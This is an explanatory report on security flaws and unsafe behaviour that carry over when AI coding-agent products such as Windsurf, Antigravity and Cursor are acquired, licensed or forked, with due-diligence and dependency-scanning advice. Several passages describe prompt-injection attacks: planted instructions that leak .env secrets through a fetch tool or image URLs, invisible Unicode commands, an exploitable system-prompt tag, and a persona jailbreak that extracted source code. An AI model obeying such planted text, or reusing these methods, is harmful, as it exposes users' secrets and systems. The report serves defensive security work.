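# Inherited flaws in AI agent products that are acquired, licensed or forked

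## What changes hands when an agent product is bought, licensed or forked

An AI agent product is software in which a language model plans a task and carries it out through tools such as a terminal, a browser or an email account. A coding agent reads a programmer's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. As with other software, a company can obtain an agent product by buying the company that owns it, paying to license its code, or forking an open-source project, which means copying the project and developing the copy separately.

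An agent product's flaws transfer along with its features. An *inherited flaw* is a security hole in the code, or an unsafe behaviour that training put into the model, that existed before the transfer and still exists in the new owner's version. It differs from an ordinary bug mainly in who knows about it. The *originator*, the party that built the product, may have had a report of the flaw for months, while the *recipient*, the party that buys, licenses or forks the product, may start with little more than the files.

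SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, on 14 August 2026. Cursor had bought Graphite the previous December and announced its purchase of Firetiger the day before the deal closed, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* (2026). SpaceX therefore took on the work of at least three companies. In November Meta bought Conductor, an app that runs coding agents in parallel (Dina, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*, 2026).

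### The parts of an agent product

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and summarizes an agent as a model plus a "harness", meaning everything around the model. The near-synonym "scaffold" is more convenient here.

Some agent products include the model's *weights*, the large files of numbers that training produces. Anyone who holds them can run the model, test it as often as they like and train it further. Other products rent a *hosted model*, sending text to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and getting text back. These products have no model files to hand over, only an account and a contract.

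The scaffold runs in a loop. It assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's request, some relevant files and a description of each tool. The model replies, perhaps with a request to run a command. The scaffold checks that request against its approval rules, then runs the command, asks the user for approval or refuses. It adds the result to the history, sends the full history back to the model, and repeats until the model finishes or hits a limit.

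The amount of code this takes varies so much that a recipient might read one scaffold in an afternoon and never finish reading another. The smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, needs about 100 lines of Python. Its single tool is a command line, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools. OpenAI's Codex puts written policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals and an operating-system sandbox between the model and the user's machine. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) found a similar spread across 13 open-source coding agents, which had between 0 and 37 tools that the model can call.

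The scaffold comes with a good deal of third-party software. For example, a desktop agent built on the Visual Studio Code editor ships with Electron, which packages the Chromium browser engine and the Node.js JavaScript runtime. The recipient gets whichever versions the originator last bundled. Many agents also connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and each connection has its own permissions.

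A buyer looking at source code may not think to ask for the stored credentials, the tests or the record of past reports. The credentials are the keys and tokens that the agent uses to act in customers' accounts, and they are kept either on the customer's machine or on the originator's servers. The tests include ordinary software tests and any collection of attacks that the originator tried against the agent. The record includes public advisories, emails from security researchers, incident notes and decisions not to fix something. It is probably the easiest of the three to hand over, but it is also easy to lose because it tends to be kept in mailboxes and ticket systems outside the codebase.

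### Three routes

Buying the company transfers more than licensing or forking its product. PYMNTS's *Skadden Partners Explain the Legal and Strategic Future of Acquihiring in AI* describes a conventional acquisition as taking over an entire operating business through a stock purchase, an asset sale or a merger. The form matters for inherited flaws. In a stock purchase, the company keeps its mailboxes and contracts. In an asset sale, the two sides agree on what moves, and a bug tracker that nobody listed can stay behind.

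Buying an agent product outright may not secure access to the model it runs on. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI gave notice in August, proposed a shutoff date of 12 November 2026, and declined to supply future models in the meantime. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off access to its Claude models for Windsurf, another coding agent company, mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Losing access affects safety as well as business, because putting a new model behind an old scaffold creates a combination that the originator may never have tested.

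Licensing the code is a narrower transaction, but in AI the licensee often also hires many of the licensor's staff. Andersen (2025), a tax consultancy, describes the "hire and license out" deal, in which a large company hires a startup's core workforce and pays up front for a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property, without buying its stock or business assets. KwokChain's *The HALO Effect* lists Inflection, Character AI, Adept, Covariant and Windsurf as startups that have made such deals.

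Windsurf's technology and staff went to two companies within days. Google paid $2.4 billion in licence fees, took no stake, and hired the chief executive, a co-founder and some of the research staff, according to Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, then agreed in July 2025 to buy what remained. The purchase included the intellectual property, product, brand, business and people, according to Cognition's lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025). Cognition also gained more than 350 enterprise customers, Verdict reported, but not the original chief executive and co-founders, VentureBeat noted. Windsurf's security mailbox presumably went to Cognition, while some of the people who might remember its contents went to Google. Google's Antigravity editor later shipped with vulnerabilities that a researcher had reported to Windsurf before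 either deal.

Anyone can fork a product without negotiating if its licence allows it. Kilo, a coding agent, began in 2025 as a fork of another coding agent, Roo Code, and Kilo (2026) reports that the two codebases share real git history, the line-by-line record of changes. Roo Code's licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone copy and change the code if they keep the legal notices, and it disclaims any warranty. Much of what surrounded the code did not carry over. Users who move from Roo to Kilo have to log in to each model provider again, because Kilo does not read the keys that Roo stored. Kilo's rebuilt version also replaced Roo's permission groups with its own rules to allow, ask or deny, so users have to rewrite any restrictions they set in Roo.

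A fork's *upstream*, the project it came from, can also stop being maintained. Roo's developers announced that they would archive their repository on 15 May 2026. By then Kilo had moved its main extension to a different upstream, OpenCode, but it kept shipping an older version with the Roo-derived code. Anyone who stays on that version depends on Kilo alone for fixes.

| | Buying the company | Licensing the code, often with hires | Forking open source |
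|---|---|---|---|
| Code | All of it, usually with its history | Whatever the licence lists, perhaps a single snapshot | Everything public, with its history |
| Weights | The originator's own; a hosted model only if its supplier agrees | Only if the licence covers them | Only if the originator published them |
| People | Most of the staff, minus anyone who left first | The ones the recipient hires | None |
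| Private bug reports | Yes, if somebody kept them and the deal includes them | Only if the contract requires them | No |
| Customers' access | Accounts and stored tokens usually come along, still working | Stays with the originator | Stays with the originator; users log in again |
| Legal duties | In a share purchase the company keeps its existing contracts and liabilities; in an asset sale the buyer takes those it agrees to, plus any the law imposes | The licence terms; the originator keeps its duties to its own customers | The conditions of the open-source licence, with no warranty in return |

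Whatever the route, the recipient also takes on duties of its own once it offers the product to users.

### Five terms

*Prompt injection* is text in a file, web page or tool result that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to summarise a bug ticket, and a stranger has added a line to the ticket instructing the agent to read the local password file and send it to a web address. The model receives the ticket and the programmer's request as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish the programmer's instructions from the stranger's, so the stranger doesn't need access to the programmer's computer.

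A *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Each entry has a number and a description, and normally names the affected product and versions. A fork under a new name can therefore contain the same faulty code without appearing in the entry. Unsafe behaviour in a model seldom gets a CVE.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, the *base model*, on new data. Because it adjusts existing weights, much of what the base model learned can survive, including behaviour the recipient does not want. For example, Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor built Composer 2 from the open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued the model's training on data that emphasised code, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, in a close imitation of the real Cursor environment.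 Cursor used the same method for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A model trained this way suits one scaffold in particular, so a recipient who moves it to another cannot assume that it will behave the same way.

*Distillation* is training one model on another model's outputs. The developer does not need access to the original model's weights, and the new model can pick up the original's errors and quirks along with its skill. The finished model file has no label showing that distillation took place.

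A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in a file. A backdoored model can pass every ordinary test because those tests do not contain the trigger.

### Four places a flaw can sit

Deskhand is a made-up desktop coding agent from a small company, used here to illustrate the next distinction. Its developers forked an open-source code editor two years ago and have merged upstream fixes irregularly since. Inside the editor, a scaffold reads and edits files, fetches web pages and runs terminal commands, some without asking the user. The company fine-tuned an open-weight model for Deskhand, partly on answers from a larger hosted model. Its servers store tokens for customers' accounts on other services so that Deskhand can read tickets and propose code changes. The company also has a test suite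 and a shared mailbox for bug reports, which two engineers check when they have time.

Some of Deskhand's flaws will be in its code. The bundled browser engine may be a year out of date, or the web-fetching tool may send data to any address without approval. Anyone who buys, licenses or forks the product gets these flaws with the code. The recipient can find them by scanning components, comparing the fork with its upstream and reading the source, and can fix them with a patch.

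Flaws in configuration are easier to overlook, since the code works as its developers intended. Deskhand's default setting, for example, might let the model decide which commands are safe to run. A scanner for known vulnerabilities would not flag this. To find it, the recipient has to read the defaults, the standing instructions and the lists of pre-approved commands, and try a fresh installation. Changing the default may not be enough, because existing customers can have the old value saved on their machines. More behaviour is moving into configuration. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same agents from April and July 2026 and saw behavioural policy move there from prompt text.

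A flaw in the weights can't be found by reading code. If Deskhand's model tends to obey instructions hidden in source files, the recipient has to run the model many times and count how often it does so. Further training may lower that rate without bringing it to zero. The flaw also affects every other product that uses the same model. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* shows flaws from these different layers in one real product. A web-reading tool that leaked data came from Windsurf's code, automatic command execution was a default setting, and obedience to invisible characters came from Google's Gemini models.

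Operating practice is the hardest of the four to see from the files. Deskhand's tokens may never expire, or a departed contractor may still have a working login to the server that holds them. Such flaws lie in accounts and staff habits, so a company that buys Deskhand inherits all of them, while a stranger who forks its editor inherits none. Finding them takes interviews, access logs and a list of who can log in to what. The recipient should also ask what the originator did by hand. If one of those two engineers used to watch the logs for strange commands, that protection ends when the engineer leaves, because it was never part of the product.

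A single attack can use all four. A stranger plants an instruction in a ticket, and the model follows it. The default setting lets the resulting command run, and the command copies a customer's token out of Deskhand's settings. The fetch tool sends the token to the stranger's server, where it still works months later because nobody set an expiry date. Fixing the fetch tool would stop this attack, but the model would be just as likely to follow the next planted ticket, and an attacker could still send data out in other ways through the terminal.

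## Obtaining the record of known flaws before the deal

The quickest way to find a flaw in an agent product is to read a report already sent to its originator. These reports often include a working attack, which the product's recipient can try on its own copy within minutes. The best time to ask for them is before signing, while the originator still wants something from the recipient. In one well-documented case, Google licensed Windsurf's code and old flaws turned up in Google's new product.

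### From Windsurf to Antigravity

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, tests coding agents by planting instructions in the material they read. In May 2025 he reported several flaws to Windsurf. The company acknowledged one report, sent on 30 May, within a few days but then sent him no updates on it, according to his Embrace The Red article *Windsurf MCP Integration*.

Google and Windsurf announced their deal on 11 July. The $2.4 billion covered a non-exclusive licence and several years' pay for the staff who moved to Google, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*. Most of Windsurf's 250 employees stayed at the company, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Swoops in to Make a $2.4 Billion Deal With a Startup*.

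In August Rehberger published four write-ups on Windsurf, part of a month-long series listed in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*. Windsurf's chief executive then got in touch to say the company was working on fixes.

The security firm Tenable had a similar experience, and its *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* gives the full timeline. On 15 July, four days after the Google deal, Tenable emailed Windsurf about an attack that leaked data through the web-reading tool `read_url_content`. After a second email, Windsurf asked Tenable to resubmit through HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform, then agreed to continue by email. In August, Windsurf said the bug was in a queue. In September, it was still considering a solution, and Tenable suggested making the tool ask the user first. Tenable published on 14 October, when no fix was available.

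Google launched Antigravity, its own coding agent, on 18 November. Rehberger wanted to know whether the flaws he had reported to Windsurf were still in Antigravity, and within about a week he published five issues.

According to Rehberger, two of the flaws in Antigravity came from Windsurf's code. Both let an attacker steal secrets from a project's `.env` file, where programmers often keep passwords and keys. In one attack, a planted instruction makes the agent read the file and then call `read_url_content` with the secrets added to the end of a web address. The attacker's server records the address, including the secrets. Antigravity ran the tool without asking the user. In the other attack, the agent writes a reply containing an image whose address includes the secrets, and the editor leaks them when it tries to load the image. Rehberger quickly reproduced this attack by planting a demonstration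 in a C source file and asking Antigravity to explain the file.

A third issue probably came from Windsurf too. Antigravity let the model use any tool on a connected MCP server without approval, and had no setting to require it. Rehberger's report of 30 May had described the same gap in Windsurf, where a comment in a source file made the agent copy a message from a private Slack channel to a public one. He doesn't say that Antigravity inherited this gap, and Google's engineers could have left out the same control independently, but inheritance seems more likely because they started from Windsurf's code.

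The fourth came from Google's own models. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that editors don't display but Gemini models can read. A file that looks harmless to a human reviewer can therefore contain instructions for the agent. Rehberger first reported this when Google's chatbot was called Bard. He writes that Google had not addressed it in the model or in the service that supplies the model, so every product built on Gemini has the same weakness. One of his August write-ups covered invisible instructions in Windsurf as well, so neither Windsurf nor Gemini made up for the other's weakness.

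The remaining issue was a default setting that let the model decide which terminal commands were safe to run. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse when told to download and run a stranger's script, but Rehberger found ways to get past both. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* adds that Google recommended this setting to new users during setup. The security firm also found webhook.site on the default list of sites the agent's browser could visit. Anyone can create a page there and record what visitors send to it.

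### Google's response

Google added data theft and command execution through prompt injection to a public list of known issues. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Google was working on fixes and would not pay bounties for new reports of either issue. Google wrote that the agent is cautious about accessing sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement".

The list was honest, but it also discouraged people from reporting more. PromptArmor did not send Google its findings because Google had indicated that it already knew of such risks. Deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) describes a flaw that was reported to Google, which closed the report the next day as "Intended Behavior" and linked to the known image leak. But the reported flaw was different. Antigravity's system prompt, the standing instructions that its scaffold gives the model, included an instruction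 to obey any message inside a certain tag and not to mention it to the user. The scaffold didn't remove that tag from web pages, so any website could use it to give the model orders. The attack worked every time with the tag and less often without it. This specific bug has an obvious fix, but someone who saw only the closed report's status would never learn of it.

Google's fixes since then have been uneven. In January 2026, Pillar Security reported that a file-search tool could run an attacker's code even in Antigravity's strictest mode. Google patched it in under eight weeks and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*. The image leak lasted much longer. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) described using it to take a key out of Antigravity in June 2026, seven months after launch. During their attack, Antigravity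 asked the user for permission to generate a "visual debug token" but showed neither the command nor the web address.

Google has also added more approval steps and restrictions:

- **MCP tools.** A user complained on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *Bug*, that the editor never showed the prompt to approve an MCP call. That suggests Google had added such a prompt, though one complaint is thin evidence.
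- **Terminal sandbox.** A sandbox limits what a command can reach on the user's machine. Google's documentation, as quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, said that the sandbox was off by default and at first available only on macOS. DeepakNess tried it and turned it off again because it kept asking for the same repair command.
- **Command-line version.** Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows tools set to request review, with the sandbox off. This is a separate program from the editor that Rehberger tested.
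- **Later releases.** In October and November 2026 Google added a permissions picker and an approval step before the agent's browser downloads a file, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Google does not appear to have announced a fix for the invisible characters or for `read_url_content`.

When Google signed in July, Rehberger's reports were about six weeks old and still private, so Google would have had to ask for them. By the November launch, his write-ups had been public for three months and Google had held its licence for four. A web search and an afternoon of testing would have found at least the two data leaks. Nothing in these dates shows that the flaws were hidden from Google. Rehberger writes that, as an outsider, he can't tell why they were still in the product. Perhaps nobody on the launch team had read the reports, or somebody had and Google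 launched anyway. To guard against both, a recipient needs to get the record and make a named person responsible for each item in it.

### What to ask for

The recipient should request original documents, because a summary leaves out the attack, which the recipient needs for testing. "Red-team results" in the table below are the findings of people the originator asked to attack its product.

| Ask for | What it should include | What a gap suggests |
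|---|---|---|
| Open vulnerability reports | Full text, attack files and correspondence, from every mailbox, web form and platform | If a popular agent has no reports, probably nobody reads the inbox |
| Closed reports, including "won't fix", "duplicate" and "intended behaviour" | The same, plus who closed each one and why | The originator may be closing reports without investigating them; treat them all as open |
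| Bug-bounty records | Rules on what qualifies, payments and rejected submissions | A small company may simply have no bounty; if the rules exclude prompt injection, expect few reports of it |
| Incidents | What happened, which customers it affected, the cause, and any near misses | "None" may mean that nobody kept logs, so ask to see the logs |
| Red-team results | Each attack, the number of attempts and successes, and the versions of the model and scaffold | Without the attacks, the recipient cannot repeat the test |
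| Failed evaluations | The score, the pass mark and what the originator did next | If every result is a pass, either somebody picked the results or the tests were too easy |
| System prompts and tool descriptions | Every version, with dates and reasons for changes | Without the history, nobody can tell which odd-looking rule is there because of a past attack |
| Mitigations outside the code | Server-side filters, blocked sites, settings at the model supplier and manual checks | "None" often means that nobody has listed them; the product may become less safe once it leaves the originator's servers |

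Closed reports deserve more time than they usually get. An originator may have closed one for a good reason that may not apply to the recipient's customers, such as a setting that all of the originator's customers used at the time. Windsurf told Tenable that an existing feature partly dealt with Tenable's attack. The feature was a dialogue box that asks whether the user trusts whoever wrote the files in a folder. Answering no disables the AI chat, so anyone who wants to use the agent has to answer yes. A recipient has to read the correspondence to judge a defence like that.

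Some records are easy to miss because the originator doesn't keep them. A bounty platform may hold the rejected submissions, and a contractor may have the only full copy of a red-team test. The model's supplier may know of weaknesses in it that the originator doesn't. The recipient should ask the originator to request this information in writing, since outsiders will rarely release it to someone they don't know.

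A licensee also needs the reports that arrive after signing. In October 2025, three months after Google's deal, the public catalogue gained an entry for a flaw in every version of Windsurf that let an attacker read and write files outside the current project. The entry, *CVE-2025-62353* (2025) from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, names only Windsurf. HiddenLayer's *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025), published the same day, describes another way to steal keys from Windsurf, using instructions hidden in a project's README file. Researchers naturally send such findings to the company whose name is on the product. Unless the licence requires that company to pass them on, the licensee will learn of them only when the public, including attackers, does. A reasonable clause would cover every report about the licensed code for as long as the licensee ships it, and set a deadline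 in days for passing each one on.

### Turning the record into a work list

Suppose a buyer sends this request to the makers of Deskhand, the made-up coding agent. The makers reply with 46 emails, a spreadsheet of test results and an offer of an hour's call with one of the two engineers who read the mailbox. The record is of little use in this form because nobody at the buyer is responsible for any of it.

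The buyer's first step is to try each attack on the version it is about to receive. Some will fail because Deskhand's developers fixed the flaw and forgot to tell the person who reported it. Those attacks are still worth keeping as tests, since a later change could bring the flaw back. Others will fail only because the test setup is wrong. The buyer needs to find and correct these setup errors before repairs begin, because if an attack never worked in the buyer's setup, its failure after a repair isn't evidence that the repair succeeded.

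Next the buyer groups the reports by cause. Nine of the emails describe the same web-fetching tool, so they become one entry with nine tests. The buyer should keep all nine, not just the clearest, because a repair that stops one version of an attack often misses another. Grouping can go too far, as when Google answered Deadbits' report about a faulty tag with a link to an image leak. Attacks that need different repairs should be separate entries.

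Each entry then gets a repair, a retest and one owner, who should be a person rather than a department. Before starting work, the owner writes down what will count as passing the retest.

| Flaw, and where it appears in the record | Owner | Fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fetch tool sends data to any address (nine emails, no reply to any) | Scaffold lead | Ask the user before contacting a new site | Run all nine attacks; the test server should receive nothing. Then try to send the same data through the terminal and through images |
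| The model decides which commands are safe (closed as "won't fix") | Product lead | Ask by default, and change the value saved on customers' machines | Check one fresh installation and one upgraded from the old version |
| The model obeys instructions in source files (failed evaluation, 31 of 200 attempts) | Model lead | Train the model further; until then, block risky actions after it reads an untrusted file | Repeat the 200 attempts, add new wordings and record the rate |
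| Customers' tokens never expire (incident note) | Infrastructure lead | Cancel the old tokens and issue ones that expire | Try an old token; it should fail |
| An engineer checks the logs for strange commands every morning (mentioned only on the call) | Security lead | Set up an automatic alert and name someone to answer it | Run a strange command and time the response |

An old token either works or doesn't, so one try settles it. The entry for the model needs a rate over many attempts.

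The buyer can sensibly leave some flaws unfixed, but the entry for each should give the reason, the person who accepted the risk and a review date. Otherwise the buyer creates its own "won't fix" list for the next owner to inherit. It also helps to give each entry a deadline tied to an event, such as signing, closing or the first release under the new name. In the Antigravity case, a rule against launching with a known data leak would have mattered more than anything in the July contract.

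### What buyers do now

There is little good evidence on how often buyers do any of this. The most relevant figures come from KPMG's *The AI blind spot in M&A*, which draws on the firm's 2025 survey of technology deals. Of the dealmakers surveyed, 66% discuss "technical/AI debt" while planning a deal, and 33% prioritize investigating it before the deal. Technical debt means shortcuts in a product that someone will have to fix later. KPMG sells due diligence, the checking a buyer does before a deal, so it benefits if buyers think they do too little of it.

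The figures also cover technical debt in general, which is broader than known flaws. A buyer could investigate technical debt thoroughly, looking at ageing code and the cost of running the model, without asking for a vulnerability report. The share of buyers that ask for closed reports or failed evaluations could therefore be far below 33%.

KPMG also argues that many buyers worry too much about technical debt, because AI tools can now clear it in a fraction of the time. That may well be true of old code, but it is less convincing for the flaws in Antigravity. Google has plenty of engineers and its own frontier models, yet the image leak still worked seven months after launch, so the leak probably didn't persist for lack of someone to write the patch.

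Black Duck, which sells software audits to acquirers, reports that many of the startups it evaluates have no policy on AI in their products, and that those with a policy often have only a paragraph in the employee handbook. Black Duck gives no numbers, and it has the same commercial interest as KPMG. Its account of one audit is more useful. The auditors asked a chatbot to imagine a rebellious twin that ignored the rules. They compared the twin's answers with the chatbot's normal ones, and used the differences to write prompts that made it reveal source code and internal settings. The attack required no special tools, so a seller with no record of anything like it has probably never tested for it.

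### When the record is incomplete

A seller who discloses forty unfixed flaws can expect a lower offer and creates written proof that it knew about them. A warranty that the list is complete gives the seller a reason to disclose, since it may have to pay later for a flaw it hid. The buyer can also check the list against what is already public. If researchers have published three attacks on the product and the list includes only one, the list is incomplete. It is also worth asking those researchers what else they reported to the seller.

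Some sellers will leave out flaws because they don't know about them. Embrace The Red's *Cline* reports that Rehberger sent several flaws to Cline, an open-source coding agent, through the project's private security page on 29 May 2025, and that nobody seemed to be reading the reports. The security firm Mindgard waited seven months for Cursor to deal with a flaw that let a malicious project run a program on the user's machine, then published it in *Cursor 0day*. Mindgard sells security testing, but its complaint fits what Rehberger and Tenable describe at Windsurf. A buyer should therefore ask for the seller's list of known flaws and also for access to the mailbox that receives security reports, or for someone to search it during a call.

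The seller may have good reasons to refuse to share its flaw reports before the deal closes. The reports contain working attacks on a product that customers are using, and the buyer may be a competitor. The deal may also fall through. OpenAI spent months trying to buy Windsurf, and if it had received every open report, it would have been left with a set of attacks on a rival's product. Competition law can also limit what rivals may share before they merge. A common solution is for an independent reviewer to read everything and tell the buyer only the number, severity and age of the flaws and which part of the product they affect. This summary is enough to set a price, though not to start repairs. The buyer then gets the full text on the day the deal closes.

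Time is also often short. Cognition agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf within days of Google's deal, which is too little time for an eight-part request. A buyer with only one day should probably ask for the open reports, the reports marked "won't fix" and the current system prompt, because the seller can export them in an hour and they are the most likely to contain a working attack. The seller can provide the rest after closing, as long as the contract says so and the buyer doesn't release anything in the meantime.

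Someone who forks an open-source agent has no seller to ask and gets only public information. A developer who forked Cline in June 2025 would have copied flaws already reported to its maintainers, but could not have seen those reports until Rehberger published them in August. The developer can still read the project's advisories, issues and release notes, search for its name and the names of other forks, and ask the maintainers directly. Attacks on other products are also useful because the same weaknesses recur across the more than a dozen agents and tools in Rehberger's August series. He found that invisible instructions worked on Google's Jules, Amazon Q, Amp and Windsurf, so anyone forking a coding agent should test it with them even if the project has never mentioned them.

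## Scanning the code for vulnerable components

Most of the code in a desktop agent comes from outside the company that sells it, and public databases list many of that code's flaws. *Software composition analysis* (SCA) lists the third-party components in a product and matches them against those databases. It needs little help from the originator, so someone who forks an open-source agent can do it as well as a buyer can. A scanner can produce a first list in minutes, but working out which results matter takes much longer.

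### From a list of files to a list of repairs

A scanner starts with the *manifests*, the files in which developers declare the packages they want. It also reads the lockfiles, which record the exact versions of those packages and of everything they depend on. The recipient should scan the finished installer as well, because build scripts often add programs that aren't listed in any manifest. In a fork of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), the "About" window normally lists the versions of VS Code, Electron, Chromium and Node.js.

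The scanner gives each component a standard name and version, and saves the result as a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components. Suppose that Deskhand ships Electron 34.5.8. In CycloneDX, a common SBOM format, a shortened entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "framework",
  "name": "electron",
  "version": "34.5.8",
  "purl": "pkg:npm/electron@34.5.8",
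  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library",
      "name": "chromium",
      "version": "132.0.6834.210",
      "cpe": "cpe:2.3:a:google:chrome:132.0.6834.210:*:*:*:*:*:*:*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `purl` line identifies a package in its registry, here npm, and the `cpe` line uses the naming scheme of the main vulnerability databases.

Next, the scanner compares each version with the ranges in those databases. OSV's *CVE-2025-7656* (2025), a record written for scanners, lists every version of Chrome before 138.0.7204.157 as affected. Deskhand's Chromium is version 132, so it matches. The OSV record doesn't mention Electron, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-7656* (2025) also lists only Google Chrome as affected, so a scanner that stopped at "electron 34.5.8" without checking the inner entry for Chromium would miss this flaw.

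Relying on Chromium's version alone causes the opposite error, making fixed flaws look unfixed. Electron's developers *backport* security fixes, which means copying individual fixes into older versions, without changing Chromium's version number. For example, Aikido (2025) lists CVE-2025-5419 as fixed in Electron 34.5.8, which still reports Chromium 132.

| Flaw | Match on Chromium 132.0.6834.210 | Match on Electron 34.5.8 | Is Deskhand affected? |
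|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-7656 | Yes: Chrome fixed it in 138.0.7204.157 | No: the record doesn't mention Electron | Yes |
| CVE-2025-5419 | Yes: Chrome fixed it in 137.0.7151.68 | No: Electron fixed it in 34.5.8 | No |

The recipient therefore needs both matches, and has to read Electron's release notes where they disagree.

The next step is to judge whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. CVE-2025-7656 is in V8, the part of Chromium that runs JavaScript. If Deskhand's fetch tool downloads a web page as plain text, the page's scripts never run and the flaw doesn't matter there. The flaw does matter if Deskhand also has a preview panel that opens pages. Reachability is harder to judge in agents than in ordinary software because the model picks the tools at run time. Nothing in Deskhand's code opens a stranger's page in the preview panel, but the model might do so if an attacker plants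 a ticket containing instructions to open one. It is safer to treat anything a tool can open as reachable, then test it.

Severity scores and triage data help with ranking, but triage data can go out of date. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-7656* (2025) shows a score of 8.8 out of 10, along with triage data from 15 July 2025, the day the flaw became public. That data lists no known exploitation, an attack that is hard to automate, and total control if the attack succeeds. Three months later a security firm published a working demonstration, so a recipient who ranks flaws by such data should also look for newer evidence.

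The fix is usually to upgrade the component to a newer version. After rebuilding the product, the recipient should scan the new installer, because the old file may still be there even if the manifest has changed.

### Cursor and Windsurf in October 2025

OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* examined Cursor and Windsurf, both built on forks of VS Code. In an earlier post from that summer, OX Security had found both on VS Code 1.99.3, four releases behind Microsoft's 1.103.2. Their Chromium was six major versions behind, while Microsoft had kept its own up to date. By October, OX had counted at least 94 known CVEs published since Cursor last updated Chromium in March.

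OX built an attack that exploits CVE-2025-7656. The victim clicks a link that opens Cursor with a pre-filled prompt for the agent to visit a web page in the editor's built-in browser. A script on the page creates a function with 40,000 arguments and calls it 100,000 times. While V8 is optimizing the function, a 32-bit calculation overflows and the browser process crashes. The same page crashed old versions of VS Code but not the current one, which is good evidence that the outdated Chromium caused the crash.

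OX demonstrated only a crash. It argued that the underlying memory corruption would also let an attacker run code, and the CVE's description mentions possible exploitation of heap corruption, but OX did not publish an attack that ran code.

The figure of 94 is probably too high, at least for Cursor. OX got its earlier count of 80 by looking up Chrome 132.0.6834.210 in the US National Vulnerability Database, which doesn't account for backported fixes, and it probably reached 94 the same way. Cursor's build of 20 October used Electron 34.5.8, which included backported fixes for at least four of the flaws that OX had singled out in the summer. One of the four was CVE-2025-4609, which had first led OX to examine the two editors and for which Google paid the finder $250,000.

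Checking for backports also changes which flaws to fix first. OX named five Chromium flaws that attackers had already exploited in real attacks. Electron 34.5.8 contains fixes for three of them, so a recipient of that build should have started with the other two, CVE-2025-6554 and CVE-2025-6558.

OX contacted both companies on 12 October. Windsurf had not replied when OX published. Cursor answered, "We consider self-DOS to be out of scope", meaning it does not treat users crashing their own editor as a security flaw. After press coverage, a user started a thread on Cursor's forum called *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*, and a staff member posted a fuller statement from the security team. Cursor accepted that it inherited known Chromium flaws and promised fixes by the end of October. It also said any realistic attack needed the user to follow a link, and that browser actions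 required approval by default.

Cursor's argument has some merit, because an attack that needs a click and an approval is less dangerous than a silent one. But if a user has set the agent to browse without asking, a planted instruction could replace the click. Another user in the thread wrote that their employer had banned Cursor over its response.

Both companies updated to a version of Chromium recent enough to fix CVE-2025-7656. Windsurf, which its owner has since renamed Devin, moved to Chromium 138.0.7204.251 on 23 October, according to its changelog (Devin, 2026). A Cursor user later found the same version in Cursor.

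Since then the two have drifted apart:

| Date | Product | VS Code | Electron | Chromium | Electron's support for that version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | Cursor | 1.99.3 | 34.5.8 | 132 | Ended 23 June 2025 |
| 23 October 2025 | Windsurf | 1.105.0 | 37.6.0 | 138 | Until 15 January 2026 |
| Late July 2026 | Cursor | 1.128 | 40.10.3 | 144 | Ended 1 July 2026 |
| 12 November 2026 | Devin Desktop, formerly Windsurf | 1.141.2 | 43.8.8 | 150 | Until 5 January 2027 |

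The support dates come from endoflife.date's *Electron*. Cursor's July versions come from the forum thread *Request*, where a user wrote on 13 October 2026 that Cursor was still on VS Code 1.128 while Microsoft had reached 1.134. Cursor's staff replied that they couldn't give a date for the next update, but they had said earlier in the thread that they continuously backport upstream security fixes. If so, Cursor may be safer than you would expect from its version numbers, but an outsider can't confirm that from the "About" window.

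### Why a fork cannot simply update

Deskhand's developers can't replace Chromium on its own, because it is part of Electron's program file. They need a newer Electron, but the editor's code was written for the old one. Microsoft adapts VS Code to each new Electron, so Deskhand's developers would normally get those changes by merging a newer VS Code. But they have rewritten some of the same files to add their agent. Where they and Microsoft have changed the same lines, a developer has to decide what to keep and then test the result. The fork's commit history shows how many of these merges its developers have put off.

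Developers who build on Electron also have little time to upgrade, because Electron supports only its three latest major versions and releases a new one every eight weeks. Electron 34 came out on 14 January 2025 and lost support on 23 June. Its last release was on 4 June, six weeks before CVE-2025-7656 became public, so Deskhand's developers cannot expect an official fix for that version.

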